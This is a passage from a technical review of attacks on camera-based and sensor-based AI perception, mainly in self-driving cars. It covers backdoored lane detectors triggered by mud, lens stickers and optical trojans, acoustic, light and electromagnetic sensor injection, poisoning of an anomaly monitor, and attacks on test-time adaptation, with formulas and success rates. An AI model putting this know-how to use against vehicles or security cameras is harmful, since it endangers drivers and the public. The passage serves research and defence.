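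More specific triggers avoid much of this problem. *CIS-BA* uses the spatial relationship between two objects as its trigger. The backdoor activated wrongly in only 0.47 to 3.92% of video frames without the correct relationship, mainly when the objects were close to the required arrangement. Han and colleagues' cones should also rarely set off a backdoor by accident, but the comparison by Zhang and colleagues suggests that a backdoor trained on cones in one position can fail when the cones appear elsewhere.

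An attacker who wants to cause one crash at a chosen place needs the backdoor to stay hidden until then, and accidental activation could reveal it. If the attacker only wants cars to become unreliable in dirty conditions, accidental activation would cause much of the intended harm.

### Fine-tuning on clean images

Training the model further on clean data (fine-tuning) can also weaken the backdoor, even if the company doesn't know the backdoor exists. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a poisoned LaneATT model and found that the score for shifted lanes, initially about 94%, fell by 3.45% after 25 passes through the data and by 7.41% after 50. If these are percentage points, and a score of 53% means no effect, 50 passes removed a little under a fifth of the attack's effect. DBALD was less durable, with its score on CULane falling from 74.2% to 63.7% after 50 passes.

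The backdoor probably survives because clean images rarely test the false association with mud. The association adds nothing to the training error on frames without mud, so training weakens it only as a side effect. Fine-tuning on muddy frames with correct labels would target it directly, but neither team reports trying this. The company would also need data that the attacker had not poisoned, which might mean changing its supplier.

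Pruning, which removes parts of the network that seem unimportant, was less useful. Removing 100 of the 512 neurons in one layer lowered BadLANE's score from 94% to 84%, but cut accuracy on clean images from 95% to 79%. With DBALD, removing 400 neurons reduced the attack's score to 16% and clean accuracy to 21%, which would leave the car without usable lane detection. Han and colleagues combined pruning with fine-tuning on SCNN but could not remove the cone backdoor without damaging the model's normal performance.

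## Stickers, water drops and tape on the lens

The dirt on the robot's lens was a trigger for a network that had already trained on mud with false labels. A mark on the lens can also mislead an unpoisoned network. Researchers have studied printed stickers, simulated raindrops, a simulated filter inside the lens, scratches and a film that bends light. These are all evasion attacks on finished models, but they matter for poisoning too, because a device that learns from its own camera would learn from marked frames while the mark stayed in place.

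### What a mark on the lens does to a frame

A car's or drone's camera focuses on things metres away, so a speck on the lens is far out of focus. Light from each point in the scene enters across the whole opening of the lens and the speck blocks only some of it, so the point looks dimmer or tinted but doesn't disappear. Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, printed solid dots on transparent film and found that each one appeared in the image as a translucent spot with soft edges. Below a certain size, a smaller dot produced a fainter spot instead of a smaller one. An attacker therefore can't use stickers to produce the fine detail that most digital attacks depend on.

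A mark on the lens moves with the camera, so it stays in the same part of every frame while the scene passes behind it. It affects one camera all the time, whereas a sticker on a stop sign affects every camera that passes, but only while the sign is in view. The attacker needs a single pattern that works on an object at many distances and angles.

A simple formula describes partial covering:

y = (1 − a)x + ac

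Here *x* is a pixel's original value, *a* is the opacity of the covering (from 0 to 1), *c* is its colour and *y* is the value the camera records. If x = 200, a = 0.3 and c = 50, then y = 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 50 = 155. A darker pixel with x = 20 becomes 29. The difference between the two pixels falls from 180 to 126, a 30% loss of contrast. In a colour image, the formula applies separately to red, green and blue. For a soft-edged dot, *a* is highest in the middle and falls towards zero at the rim.

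Blur mixes neighbouring pixels. The point-spread function *k* describes how light from a single point spreads over the image, and the blurred frame *z* is the convolution of the sharp frame with *k*:

z(i, j) = Σᵤ Σᵥ k(u, v) · x(i − u, j − v)

Blur spreads each pixel's light over its surroundings in the proportions given by *k*, and each pixel of *z* is the sum of the light that arrives there. The values of *k* are never negative and add up to 1, so blur moves light around without adding any. Suppose a row of pixels at the edge of a sign has the values 0, 0, 90, 90, with more 0s to the left and more 90s to the right. If *k* spreads each pixel's light equally over itself and its two neighbours, the row becomes 0, 30, 60, 90, and the sharp edge turns into a ramp. Sound that shakes a camera can also blur frames, even with nothing on the lens.

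A printed dot mostly covers, a water drop mostly blurs and distorts, and a greasy smear can do both.

### Stickers that turn one object into another

Li and colleagues used the covering formula to design stickers with six coloured dots. In this white-box attack, each sticker was meant to make the classifier ResNet-50 label one kind of object as another.

When the program could choose any colour and opacity, it found patterns that no printer could produce. One of these made the network label street signs as "projector" in 83% of test images, but only when applied digitally. The researchers therefore first photographed the same scene with and without a printed dot, repeated this for 50 dots, and fitted the formula to the results. They then limited the program's search to dots that the camera would record roughly as predicted.

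They put the finished stickers on a real camera and filmed real objects from different angles and distances. Each of the five videos had 1,000 frames.

| Object filmed | Intended wrong output | Frames with the correct output | Frames with the intended output | Frames with another output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard | Mouse | 271 | 548 | 181 |
| Keyboard | Space bar | 320 | 522 | 158 |
| Street sign | Guitar pick | 194 | 605 | 201 |
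| Street sign | Envelope | 222 | 525 | 253 |
| Coffee mug | Candle | 330 | 427 | 243 |

The attack success rate averaged 52%, and the classifier's accuracy averaged 27%. The stickers may not have caused every error. The network recognised only 85% of keyboards and 64% of street signs in ordinary test images, and the paper gives no accuracy for the same objects filmed through a clean lens. The errors the attack intended are better evidence of the stickers' effect, because without a sticker the network almost never labelled a keyboard as a mouse or a street sign as a guitar pick. However, successive frames of a video look much alike, so 5,000 frames from five videos amount to far fewer than 5,000 independent tests.

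The stickers worked better in front of a real camera than as digital edits. When Li and colleagues added the dots to test images by software, the success rate was 36% for getting a keyboard classified as a mouse and 34% for getting a street sign classified as a guitar pick. Attacks usually work less well in front of a real camera. The stickers probably did better there because each video showed a single object, while the test images showed many different keyboards and signs. The 49.6% success rate in the paper's abstract is also a digital result, for a pattern with ten dots.

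### Hiding stop signs from a detector

A driver would probably notice if a car suddenly failed to recognise anything, so in *The Translucent Patch*, Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues (2020) tried to hide only stop signs from the object detector YOLOv5. Their program adjusts the patch to reduce four quantities at once: the detector's confidence in stop signs, the overlap between its predicted box and the real sign, any change in its confidence about other objects, and the difference between the patch's colours and printable ones.

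They printed the patch, attached it to a webcam and pointed the webcam at driving videos on a computer screen rather than at a real road. They used the detector's output without a patch as the reference and counted the objects it missed with each covering.

| Covering on the lens | Stop signs missed | Other objects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised patch | 42.27% | 21.54% |
| Patch with random shapes | 20.57% | 19.27% |
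| Plain red film | 93.3% | 82.7% |
| Plain cyan film | 98.9% | 81.6% |

The random patch hid about a fifth of both the stop signs and the other objects. Optimising the patch added about 22 percentage points for stop signs and only 2 for other objects. These increases measure the effect of the design better than the 42% figure alone. The plain films hid nearly all the signs, but they also hid most other objects, much as a fully blocked lens would. With the optimised patch, the detector often did find the sign eventually, but too late to give a car much time to respond.

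Zolfi and colleagues compare the 42.27% physical result with a digital result of 42.47%, but the two figures measure different things, so their closeness is little evidence that the attack works as well physically as it does digitally. The physical figure is the share of signs missed at one confidence threshold, while the digital figure is the fall in average precision, a score that summarises missed and false detections across thresholds.

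They also put plain coloured films over the front camera of a Tesla Model X. With a cyan film, the car's display showed a red traffic light as green. With a red film, the car failed to detect a stop sign. In the covering formula, a cyan film weakens the lamp's red light and adds green and blue, which helps to explain the first result. They reported no success rates for these demonstrations. Judging by how the films affected YOLOv5, the car may well have missed many other things at the same time.

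### How much of AdvRain was physical

Raindrops would look less suspicious than coloured dots. *AdvRain* (Guesmi, Hanif and Shafique, 2023) describes a program that blurs drop-shaped areas of an image, adds a fish-eye distortion and searches for the positions that most reduce a classifier's accuracy. The program concentrates on areas highlighted by Grad-CAM, a method that estimates which parts of an image influenced a network's output.

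According to the abstract, 20 drops lowered accuracy by more than 45 percentage points for the network VGG-19 on ImageNet photographs and by more than 40 for ResNet-34 on Caltech-101, a smaller collection. In the detailed results, smaller drops lowered accuracy by 41 points for VGG-19 and 31 for ResNet-34, and larger drops lowered it by 63 and 45. Accuracy started at 100% in every case, so the researchers presumably chose images that the networks had classified correctly.

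In one comparison, randomly placed drops lowered accuracy by 3 points, while drops in optimised positions lowered it by 60. The kind of object also mattered. With 20 small drops, VGG-19 still recognised 82% of parrots but only 22% of Walker hounds. ImageNet includes 120 breeds of dog, many of them similar, so a network that loses a few details can easily choose the wrong breed.

Guesmi and colleagues describe printing the drops on a translucent sticker and fixing it to a lens, but they report results only for edited images. Printing might change the effect considerably, because ink on a transparent sheet mostly covers what is behind it, while the simulated drops blur and distort it. Real water would also blur and distort, but an attacker could hardly control where each drop settled, and randomly placed drops did little harm in the comparison. The researchers expect the effect to depend on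 the camera, the lens coating, the light and the exact placement of the sticker.

### An altered lens that works with a patch in the scene

In *Can Optical Trojans Assist Adversarial Perturbations?*, Boloor, Wu and colleagues argue that an inspector can see stickers, and that a simple accuracy test would reveal a problem because stickers cause errors all the time. Their Optical Trojan is a patterned filter that a dishonest manufacturer or distributor hides inside the lens. It is meant to have little effect on ordinary scenes but strengthen the effect of a small adversarial patch on an object.

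The filter works by changing the shape of the blur. When an object is out of focus, its point-spread function takes the shape of the lens opening, so a patterned opening produces a patterned *k*. The design process chooses *k* together with the patches *δ* to minimise

L(f((x + δ) ∗ k), t) + ω · max(L(f(x ∗ k), y) − L(f(x), y), 0)

summed over a set of images. Here *f* is the network, ∗ stands for convolution, *y* is the true label and *t* is the label the attacker wants. The first term is small when the network outputs *t* for a patched object seen through the altered lens. The second is a penalty if the filter makes the network worse on scenes without a patch. A larger *ω* makes the altered lens harder to notice but weakens the attack.

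For one pair of classes, German shepherds and garbage trucks, the filter raised the patch's success rate from 42% to 68% and lowered accuracy without the patch from 84% to 76%. Across 49 random pairs of classes, a medium value of *ω* typically gave a gain of nearly 10% with a fairly small loss of accuracy.

Boloor and colleagues ran all their experiments in simulation. They allowed for defocus, sensor noise and changes in image size, but designed a separate patch for each image. That would be difficult on a road, where a passing camera sees the same sign in hundreds of different frames. The attack resembles a backdoor with the patch as its trigger, but the attacker doesn't change the training data or the model's parameters, and replacing the lens stops the attack.

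The researchers also propose a test for altered lenses. A buyer photographs a calibration image, estimates *k* from the photograph and compares it with a smooth, bell-shaped blur. One threshold separated all the altered lenses in the study from the ordinary ones, but the researchers calculated it from those same lenses. An attacker who knew about the test could probably design a smoother filter.

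### Scratches and a film that bends light

A scratch on the lens needs no patch in the scene, and it can go unnoticed until a headlight or strong reflection appears in the right place. The scratch then scatters the bright, compact light into a streak. He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) used such streaks in *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* to mislead networks that estimate distance from a single image. These networks rely on cues such as outlines and shading, which a streak across a vehicle disturbs.

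On images from the driving dataset nuScenes, the attack made vehicles appear up to 32% closer or 36% farther away than they should have. At these extremes, a network that normally places a car at 50 metres would place it at 34 or 68 metres. Real scratched covers of acrylic and glass also produced depth errors well beyond the normal fluctuation. The attacker needs access to the camera only once, for instance while the car is parked, but also needs approximate knowledge of the camera and the type of model.

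A film on the lens can also shift the view without blurring it. In *Perspective-Shift Attacks Against Optical Perception Sensors*, Calipari, Kühr and colleagues used a material that bends light by a fixed angle. The camera then captures the view in a different direction, but the car's software still processes the images as if the camera pointed straight ahead. The covering and blur formulas don't describe this effect, because the film ideally moves each pixel without changing its value. With a 20° shift, an object 20 metres straight ahead would appear about 7 metres to one side (20 × tan 20° ≈ 7.3), or roughly two lanes away.

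The team tested the attack in simulation, in the laboratory and on an autonomous research vehicle, according to the abstract in USENIX's *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions* (2026). A 20° shift significantly affected camera-based lane detection and software that tracks the car's movement with a laser scanner. Such errors could steer a car into the opposite lane. The shift changed the positions of detected objects but hardly affected the detector's confidence, so a warning system that checked only for low confidence would probably miss it. The researchers propose checking for optical traces of the film and for inconsistencies in the scene.

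### If the model learned from the marked frames

The experiments with stickers, raindrops and altered lenses never changed the networks' parameters, so the effect of training on marked frames has to be inferred. That effect depends mainly on who or what supplies the labels.

**Honest labels.** Training on correctly labelled images taken through translucent dots on the lens should help the model recognise signs despite the dots, just as it would with stickers on the sign. Guesmi and colleagues suggest a defence of this kind, adding images with simulated raindrops to the training set, but they did not test it.

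A permanent sticker is also a poor shortcut because, unlike the billboard pictures, it looks the same whether the light is red or green. Within one camera's data, it therefore does not help the model predict the label.

Honest labels help only if enough of the scene is still visible. If the model could learn the opacity and colour of a covering, it could in principle reverse the formula:

x = (y − ac) / (1 − a)

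For the pixel in the earlier example, (155 − 15) / 0.7 gives back the original 200. But the division magnifies rounding errors and sensor noise, by a factor of 1.4 at an opacity of 0.3 and by a factor of 20 at 0.95. At an opacity of 1, every pixel has the value *c*, so the original image can't be recovered. Someone labelling frames from a heavily smeared lens might also enter "no sign" because they can't see the sign, and the model would then learn from a wrong label.

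Even with correct labels, a model could learn a false association when a company combines data from many cars. If the car with the sticker drives mostly on motorways, the mark will rarely appear with a stop sign, and the model could learn to treat the mark as evidence that no stop sign is present. In Guo and Qian's backdoor attack, a network learned to respond to the traces of one particular phone camera, although the attacker controlled the labels and the training. Scratches carry a similar risk even within one car's data, because they cause streaks mainly when there are headlights or strong reflections.

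The light-bending film could cause harm later even if the training is honest. A network that learns to steer by copying a human driver while the film is on the lens could learn to compensate for the shifted image, because the driver sees the road correctly. If somebody then removed the film, the network might keep compensating and steer to one side.

If the device uses its own outputs as training labels, training could reinforce the error. In the video of the street sign, the classifier output "guitar pick" in 605 frames, "street sign" in 194 and something else in 201. Suppose the network were trained on these labels and could not tell the frames apart. It would minimize the usual training error by giving "guitar pick" a probability of about 61% and "street sign" about 19% in every frame. Since a classifier outputs the most probable label, it would then output "guitar pick" every time, and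 the attack success rate would rise from 61% to 100%.

Training a detector on its own outputs could also correct an error. With the translucent patch, the detector still found about 58% of the stop signs, so most of the labels for signs would be right. In this simplified picture, training would strengthen the answer that was already most common. A real system might instead keep only confident outputs, in which case many missed signs would drop out of the training set. If it treated everything without a label as background, it would learn that the missed signs were background.

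The model might keep misreading street signs after the sticker is removed. While the sticker is on the lens, it appears in frames of every object, including many that the model still labels correctly, so the street sign predicts the label "guitar pick" and the sticker alone doesn't. If the device also trained on clean frames with correct labels, the model would be more likely to learn to associate the error with the combination of sign and sticker. The sticker would then act as a trigger, much as mud did in lane detection.

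A mark on the lens would probably have the strongest effect on a model that learns on a single device, because every new frame would show the mark and no footage from other cars would dilute it.

Developers already use a detector's outputs as labels for convenience. Two of the datasets that Zolfi and colleagues used had labels only for traffic signs, so the researchers used YOLOv5 to label the cars, pedestrians and other objects in images without a patch. If a patch had been on the lens when the images were recorded, the labels would have omitted any objects that the detector missed.

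A company that labels recordings after a drive could avoid some of these mistakes. The detector often recognised a stop sign once the car was close to it, so software could follow the sign back through earlier frames and label it correctly before training, even where the patch had hidden it.

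## Sound, light and electrical interference with sensors

An attacker can corrupt a sensor's readings by directing sound, light or electrical signals at the hardware, without touching the lens or changing the scene. In most studies of such interference, the corrupted readings only mislead a model that has already been trained. Ino, Yoshida and colleagues (*Data Poisoning Attack against Neural Network-Based On-Device Learning Anomaly Detector*, 2024) instead used sound to poison a system that learns to monitor factory machines. They attacked a real sensor, but it was an accelerometer, which measures vibration, rather than a camera.

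### A fault that the monitor learned as normal

The monitor learns how a machine normally vibrates and then raises an alarm if the vibration changes. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. The network reconstructs familiar vibrations well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the monitor treats a large reconstruction error as a sign of abnormal vibration. Nobody labels the data, because the user starts a training phase and the monitor treats everything it measures during that phase as normal.

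A machine can have several normal states, such as different speeds, so the monitor can keep a separate small model for each. A drift detector decides when to add one. It stores the average of the readings that trained the current model and keeps a second average of the readings that arrive afterwards, which it updates each time:

C_new = (N·C + x) / (N + 1)

Here *C* is the average of the *N* readings so far and *x* is the latest reading. If the distance between the two averages exceeds a limit, the monitor treats this as a new normal state of the machine and trains a new model on the incoming readings. Suppose ordinary readings are at 0, the limit is 2 and the attacker produces readings at 5. After 30 ordinary readings, 20 false ones bring the second average to 2, and the next one pushes it over the limit. A disturbance would therefore trigger a new model only if it lasted long enough.

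Ino and colleagues glued two cooling fans together so that one accelerometer could measure both. One fan was healthy, and the other had a weight on one blade, which added a slow vibration. While only the healthy fan was running, they played a tone that made the accelerometer's moving parts resonate. The tone's frequency was far higher than that of the faulty fan's vibration, but a sensor that takes readings too slowly records a fast vibration as a slow one. At 100 readings a second, for example, a vibration of 103 cycles a second looks like one of 3 cycles a second. By adjusting the tone's pitch and loudness, they closely imitated the faulty fan's vibration in the sensor's readings.

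The drift detector registered the change, and the monitor trained a second model on the false vibration. When the faulty fan actually ran later, the second model reconstructed the fan's vibration well and the monitor reported "normal". Without the attack, the monitor had correctly reported the same fault.

The drift detector made this possible because of how the monitor combines its models. It judges each reading by the smallest error that any of them produces:

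e(x) = min(e₁(x), e₂(x), …)

An extra model can lower this value but never raise it, so adding one can only widen the range of vibrations that count as normal. The original model stays intact, and the healthy fan still gets the right result, so the user has little reason to suspect anything. The same group had earlier poisoned a version with only one model, so this kind of attack doesn't require drift detection, although drift detection does give the poison a separate model.

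The study is a single demonstration without a success rate. The researchers set the alarm threshold by hand and ran the learning on a PC, although the method is designed for small devices. The attack also works only if the attacker knows in advance what the fault will look like and the user doesn't check the readings or the training.

### What a camera version would need

Ino and colleagues expect the threat to apply to every system that uses sensors, but they tested only this one. A similar attack on a camera would work only if the interference altered the frames in a way that suited the attacker and the device learned from those frames without anyone checking them.

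Interference can alter a camera's frames, but imitating a chosen scene is much harder than imitating a vibration because a frame contains millions of values. Ino and colleagues had to reproduce only a single peak in a frequency spectrum. Most interference with cameras produces blur, darkness or stripes.

This might still be enough for some purposes. Suppose a security camera used a similar monitor to detect tampering. If the monitor learned dark frames as a second normal state during setup, it might not raise an alarm when a burglar later covered the lens. No study appears to have tested this.

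### Sound that blurs the picture

Many phones and some other cameras use accelerometers and gyroscopes to steady the image. When these sensors register movement, the stabiliser shifts the lens or corrects the image to compensate. In *Poltergeist*, Ji, Cheng and colleagues (2021) used sound to make the sensors register movement that had not happened. The stabiliser compensated for it and blurred a picture that would otherwise have been sharp.

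For sideways movement, the length of the blur in the image is

d = (f / 2u) · a · T²

where *a* is the false acceleration, *T* the exposure time, *f* the focal length and *u* the distance to the object. A camera with acceleration *a* would move by aT²/2 during the exposure, and the factor f/u converts this into a distance on the sensor. Doubling the exposure time therefore makes the blur four times as long. False rotation and false forward movement produce circular and radial blur.

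Ji and colleagues first used software to blur 400 images from two driving datasets and tested five trained object detectors on them. They could hide every object they chose. It was much harder to make a detector report a specific kind of object that was not there, with average success rates between 17% and 46%.

They then mounted a Samsung S20 phone in a car and placed a speaker about 10 centimetres from it. They recorded a five-second video for each attack while the car drove through a city, and later ran a detector on the frames.

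| Scene | Hiding an object | Creating an object | Changing an object |
|---|---|---|---|
| City lane | Person, 98.1% | Truck, 17.1% | Car to bus, 81.4% |
| Crossroads | Car, 100% | Bus, 75.7% | Car to boat, 54.4% |
| Tunnel | Car, 100% | Truck, 43.9% | Traffic light to person, 15.0% |
| Campus road | Car, 95.2% | Person, 37.9% | Car to person, 21.7% |

The averages were 98.3%, 43.7% and 43.1% across 12 short videos. Hiding an object only requires destroying information, which blur does well. The attacker needs a camera of the same model to study, and the researchers computed a separate blur for each scene from a clear image of it. They did not attack a car's built-in cameras. No detector trained on the blurred frames, so this was an evasion attack, not data poisoning.

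*TPatch* (2024) uses a printed patch that misleads a model only when sound blurs the camera's image. Like the Optical Trojan filter, it resembles a backdoor but leaves the model unchanged.

Sound can also disturb a camera that has no stabiliser. In *Giving AI a Headache*, Villavicencio-Garduño, Eren and colleagues (2026) filmed 100 images on a monitor with a webcam and ran the trained detector YOLO11 on the videos. At certain low pitches, the detection rate, defined as the share of detections with at least 50% confidence, fell by nearly 10%. This rate does not directly measure missed objects. The researchers suggest that low sounds could work from farther away than ultrasound, but they fixed the webcam rigidly to the speaker, so the experiment shows how vibration affects the webcam and provides little evidence about sound that reaches it through the air.

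### Pulsed light that darkens the picture

A camera with high dynamic range (HDR) can show detail in both bright and dark parts of a scene. One common method is to take several exposures of different lengths in quick succession and merge them. Short exposures preserve detail in the bright areas and long ones in the dark areas, but the method relies on the lighting staying the same throughout.

Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, broke this assumption by aiming a pulsed light at the camera. A long exposure may catch several pulses while a short one catches none, so the exposures no longer match. The merged frame can then come out too bright or even almost black. Manufacturers don't disclose how their cameras merge exposures, so the researchers couldn't determine the exact cause. The attacker needs a clear line of sight to the camera but no access to it.

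They tested seven cameras indoors in low light, from two metres away. They compared the pulses with a steady light and with irregular flashing to separate the effect of the timing from that of a bright light. The table shows the share of frames that were at least 80% darker than in each comparison.

| Camera | Compared with steady light | Compared with irregular flashing |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 50.0% | 24.9% |
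| Wyze Battery Cam Pro | 33.7% | 33.5% |
| Raspberry Pi Camera Module 3 | 0% | 8.0% |
| Raspberry Pi HQ, without HDR | 1.0% | 6.3% |
| Kodak PixPro FZ45, onn Indoor Camera, Raspberry Pi AI Camera | 0% | 0% |

Half of the iPhone's frames collapsed in brightness, but the median frame was still brighter than under steady light. The Wyze security camera switched on its spotlight or infrared mode in all ten trials with the pulsed light, as if the scene were dark, and in none of the trials with the other lights. Some of the remaining cameras mainly produced brighter pictures. The camera without HDR also lost at least half its brightness in 27 to 30% of frames, so pulsed light can also disturb cameras in ways that don't depend on HDR.

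Distance and ambient light weaken the attack. On the iPhone, the change in brightness at eight metres was about a fifth of that at two metres, and ordinary room lighting suppressed most of the change. In simulated daytime conditions, brightness changed by less than about 8% even at the closest distance.

The eighth device was a comma 3X, a driver-assistance unit, in a parked car. The area around a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness in 23% of frames, while a pedestrian and a speed-limit sign became brighter amid glare. The unit's display stopped showing a planned path, but the researchers could not determine why. They did not measure whether any model misidentified an object, and they did not train a model on the frames. The study therefore shows that light can corrupt a camera's output, which is only the first step towards evasion or poisoning.

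Domeke and colleagues also tested a filter that discards exposures with abnormal brightness before the rest are merged. It caught the corrupted exposure in all 756 simulated cases and reduced the median brightness error from 60% to 13%. But the simulations corrupted only the longest of three exposures, and the filter has not run inside a commercial camera.

### Electrical signals that add stripes

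The cable between an image sensor and its processor can act as an antenna. *Modeling Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Camera-based Smart Systems* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) describes how a radio signal picked up by the cable can turn a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. The sensor sends the image row by row. If a row arrives damaged, the processor drops it and moves the next row up.

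In the Bayer pattern, rows of green and red pixels alternate with rows of blue and green ones. After one row is lost, the processor assigns the wrong colours to the rows that follow, reading blue values as green and green values as red. This produces a coloured strip across the picture, which ends when the loss of another row restores the order. If *m* separate rows are lost, the picture has *m*/2 strips, rounded up. Five lost rows produce three strips, the last of which reaches the bottom of the frame.

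Zhang and colleagues attacked an image sensor connected to a Raspberry Pi, a small computer, while the sensor photographed 100 pictures on a monitor. They then used software to remove the rows lost in the attack from clean images. Before colour processing, the simulated and real results were about as similar as two clean photographs of the same picture. Object detectors performed similarly on both, with no statistically significant difference, though this doesn't prove that the effects are identical.

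They used the simulation to test trained models on public datasets, with 1 to 20 strips in random positions. Performance fell by 19 to 51% for object detection, 16 to 31% for image classification and 6 to 22% for face recognition, but by no more than about 1% for depth estimation. The largest drop, 53%, was for a model that outlines individual objects. Some of the loss may come from converting the datasets' finished images back into raw sensor data, which typically lowers performance by 5 to 20% by itself.

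An attacker can also send signals through a camera's power supply to put stripes into its images, as *CamPI* (2026) describes. An optimisation program chooses the signal so that the stripes mislead a classifier. In simulation, an attacker with full knowledge of the model changed the output for an average of 96.8% of test images across seven classifiers, with a range of 90.6% to 99.8%. Any change of label counted, so these figures don't show how often an attacker could obtain a particular label. The researchers also produced stripes on six commercial cameras, including security cameras. Those tests showed only that the interference works and did not give a misclassification rate for each camera. *CamPI* is another evasion attack, since the classifiers were already trained.

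On some hardware, interference can create more precise patterns than stripes. *Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors* (2021) describes using it to place a logo in an otherwise empty image from a CCD sensor, an older type that moves electrical charge across the chip before reading it. The sensor can't distinguish charge produced by light from charge produced by interference. *GhostShot* (2025) also targets CCD cameras. *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2025) reports coloured patterns that cause serious errors in object detectors. An attacker with this much control would come closer to imitating a chosen state, as Ino and colleagues did with vibration, but would still need a device that learns from the altered images.

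### Training on striped frames with correct labels

Zhang and colleagues trained models on corrupted frames as a defence. They added simulated strips to 700 images, kept the correct labels and moved the boxes around objects to allow for the lost rows. They then trained three detectors further on these images and, for comparison, on the same images without strips. The table gives a standard detection score from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

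| Detector | Clean images, before training | Striped images, before training | Striped images, after training on clean ones | Striped images, after training on striped ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| YOLOX | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

Training on striped images helped all three detectors, as expected with honest labels, but the gains were modest. The abstract reports a recovery of up to 91% of performance. This is the share of its clean score that YOLOX kept on one measure, up from 78% without training on striped images. The researchers did not report how the newly trained detectors performed on clean images. That result would matter most to someone who wanted to use stripes as poison, because it would show whether the damage lasts after the interference stops.

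In *Phantom Menace*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a similar benefit for models that turn camera images and spoken instructions into a robot's movements. They simulated six kinds of interference with cameras, including lasers, ultrasound and electromagnetic signals, and confirmed the weaknesses on a real robotic arm. Mixing simulated attacks into the training data made the models more robust without reducing their performance on clean data. In both studies the researchers controlled the training and supplied correct answers, which a device learning by itself would not have.

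### A hypothetical laser at a train station

*How poisoned data can trick AI* (FIU News, 2025), by computer scientists Hadi Amini and Ervin Moore, describes a hypothetical attack in which a camera system learns from the interference. Cameras at a train station report whether a docking bay is free. An attacker flashes a red laser at them for 30 days, and the system mistakes it for a train's brake light and labels the bay "occupied". The system gradually learns to treat the flash as a valid signal and holds back other trains. Amini and Moore did not test this, and they describe data poisoning of physical infrastructure as rare.

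The first half of the scenario is plausible, since *GhostShot* lists an earlier attack in which a laser made a system read a green traffic light as red. But the flashes would poison the system only if it trained on its own wrong labels. It might then make the same mistake with less light, or when a worker walks past with a red lamp. If the labels came from sensors on the track instead, 30 days of flashes labelled "free" would probably teach the system to ignore the laser.

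## Models that adapt to blurred and blocked frames

Training on striped frames made detectors more robust because researchers supplied the correct labels. Test-time adaptation adjusts a deployed model without labels, so someone who smears or blocks the lens also controls the data used to adjust the model. Several studies have shown that malicious images can corrupt models as they adapt, but these studies used edited image files and did not place anything in front of a camera.

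### Two ways to adapt without labels

A network's inner layers compute features, such as the strength of edges in part of a frame. Blur weakens edges, so these features come out lower than they did during training. Batch normalisation, a common component of image networks, puts each feature on a standard scale:

z = γ · (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

Here *x* is the feature's value, μ its stored average and σ² its stored variance. The small constant ε prevents division by zero, and γ and β are a scale and a shift that the network learned in training. The first kind of adaptation updates the stored average with every new batch of frames:

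μ_new = (1 − m) · μ_old + m · μ_batch

The variance follows the same rule. Suppose a feature averages 1.0 on clear frames and 0.4 on blurred ones, and each batch moves the stored average 10% of the way towards that batch's average (m = 0.1). The first blurred batch lowers the stored average to 0.94, and ten bring it to about 0.61. If somebody then wipes the lens, ten clear batches raise it only to about 0.86, and getting within 0.01 of the original value takes 35. Until then, the network treats ordinary clear frames as if they had unusually strong edges.

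A blocked lens would also lower the stored variance, because dark frames are nearly identical and their own variance is close to zero. Ten batches of them would cut the stored variance to about 35% of its original value. Once the lens was clear again, the layer would exaggerate differences between features by a factor of about 1.7.

Some methods ignore the stored values and normalise with the current batch alone. A smear stops affecting the normalisation as soon as a batch contains only clear frames, but each image's output depends on the other images in its batch.

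The second kind of adaptation makes predictions more confident by minimising their entropy:

H = −Σ_c p_c log p_c

where p_c is the probability the model gives to class *c*. A prediction of 60% "no sign" and 40% "stop sign" has an entropy of 0.67, and a prediction of 90% and 10% has an entropy of 0.33. Tent, a widely used method, averages the entropy over a batch and takes one small step to reduce it:

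γ_new = γ − η · ∂H/∂γ

Tent changes β in the same way as γ. The update tends to strengthen the model's current top prediction, so it can reinforce a mistake, much as training on a model's own outputs can. Tent normalises with the current batch only, but its changes to γ and β carry over to later batches and can outlast the blur.

### Malicious images in a shared batch

*Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Distribution Invading Attack. The attacker adds a few altered images to a batch, which shift the normalisation so that the model misclassifies other people's unaltered images. The attacker has white-box access to the model and can see the other images in the batch.

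The researchers used three standard collections of artificially corrupted images. CIFAR-10-C has small images in ten classes, with 15 kinds of corruption, including blur, fog and noise, at five levels of severity. CIFAR-100-C has 100 classes, and ImageNet-C has larger images with similar corruptions. Each batch held 200 images, and the error rates below are for the unaltered ones.

| Collection | Malicious share | Batch normalisation only, no attack | Batch normalisation only, attack | Tent, no attack | Tent, attack |
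|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 20% | 10.73% | 28.02% | 10.47% | 27.01% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 20% | 34.52% | 58.41% | 33.31% | 54.44% |
| ImageNet-C | 10% | 47.79% | 79.03% | 45.45% | 75.01% |

The attacker could also make the model assign a chosen wrong label to a chosen image. On ImageNet-C, this worked in at least 92.8% of trials for each of the six adaptation methods tested, using ten malicious images per batch.

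These attacks mainly exploited the normalisation. Where a method recalculates the normalisation for every batch, the damage ends with the batch, so the results show interference between images more than lasting poisoning. The attacker's images must also be in the same batch as the victim's, which is easiest to arrange on an online service with many users. A drone that adapted to its own video at 30 frames a second could fill a batch of 200 in under seven seconds. A crafted object in view for a second or two might affect the surrounding frames in that batch, but the researchers did not test a printed object.

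Malicious images can be made to look like bad weather. When they made up 10% of an ImageNet-C batch, simulated snow produced the attacker's chosen label in 64 to 68% of trials and simulated fog in 72 to 84%, depending on the adaptation method. The attacker calculated the snow and fog from the model's internals, and nobody can control real weather that precisely.

### Damage that outlasts the malicious images

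In *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, Cong, He and colleagues (2023) measured how poisoned images affect a model's performance on later images. In their attack, TePA, the attacker knows the target model's adaptation method but not its architecture or parameters, and usually designs the poisoned images on a substitute model. The researchers fed these images to the target model and then tested it on 1,000 others.

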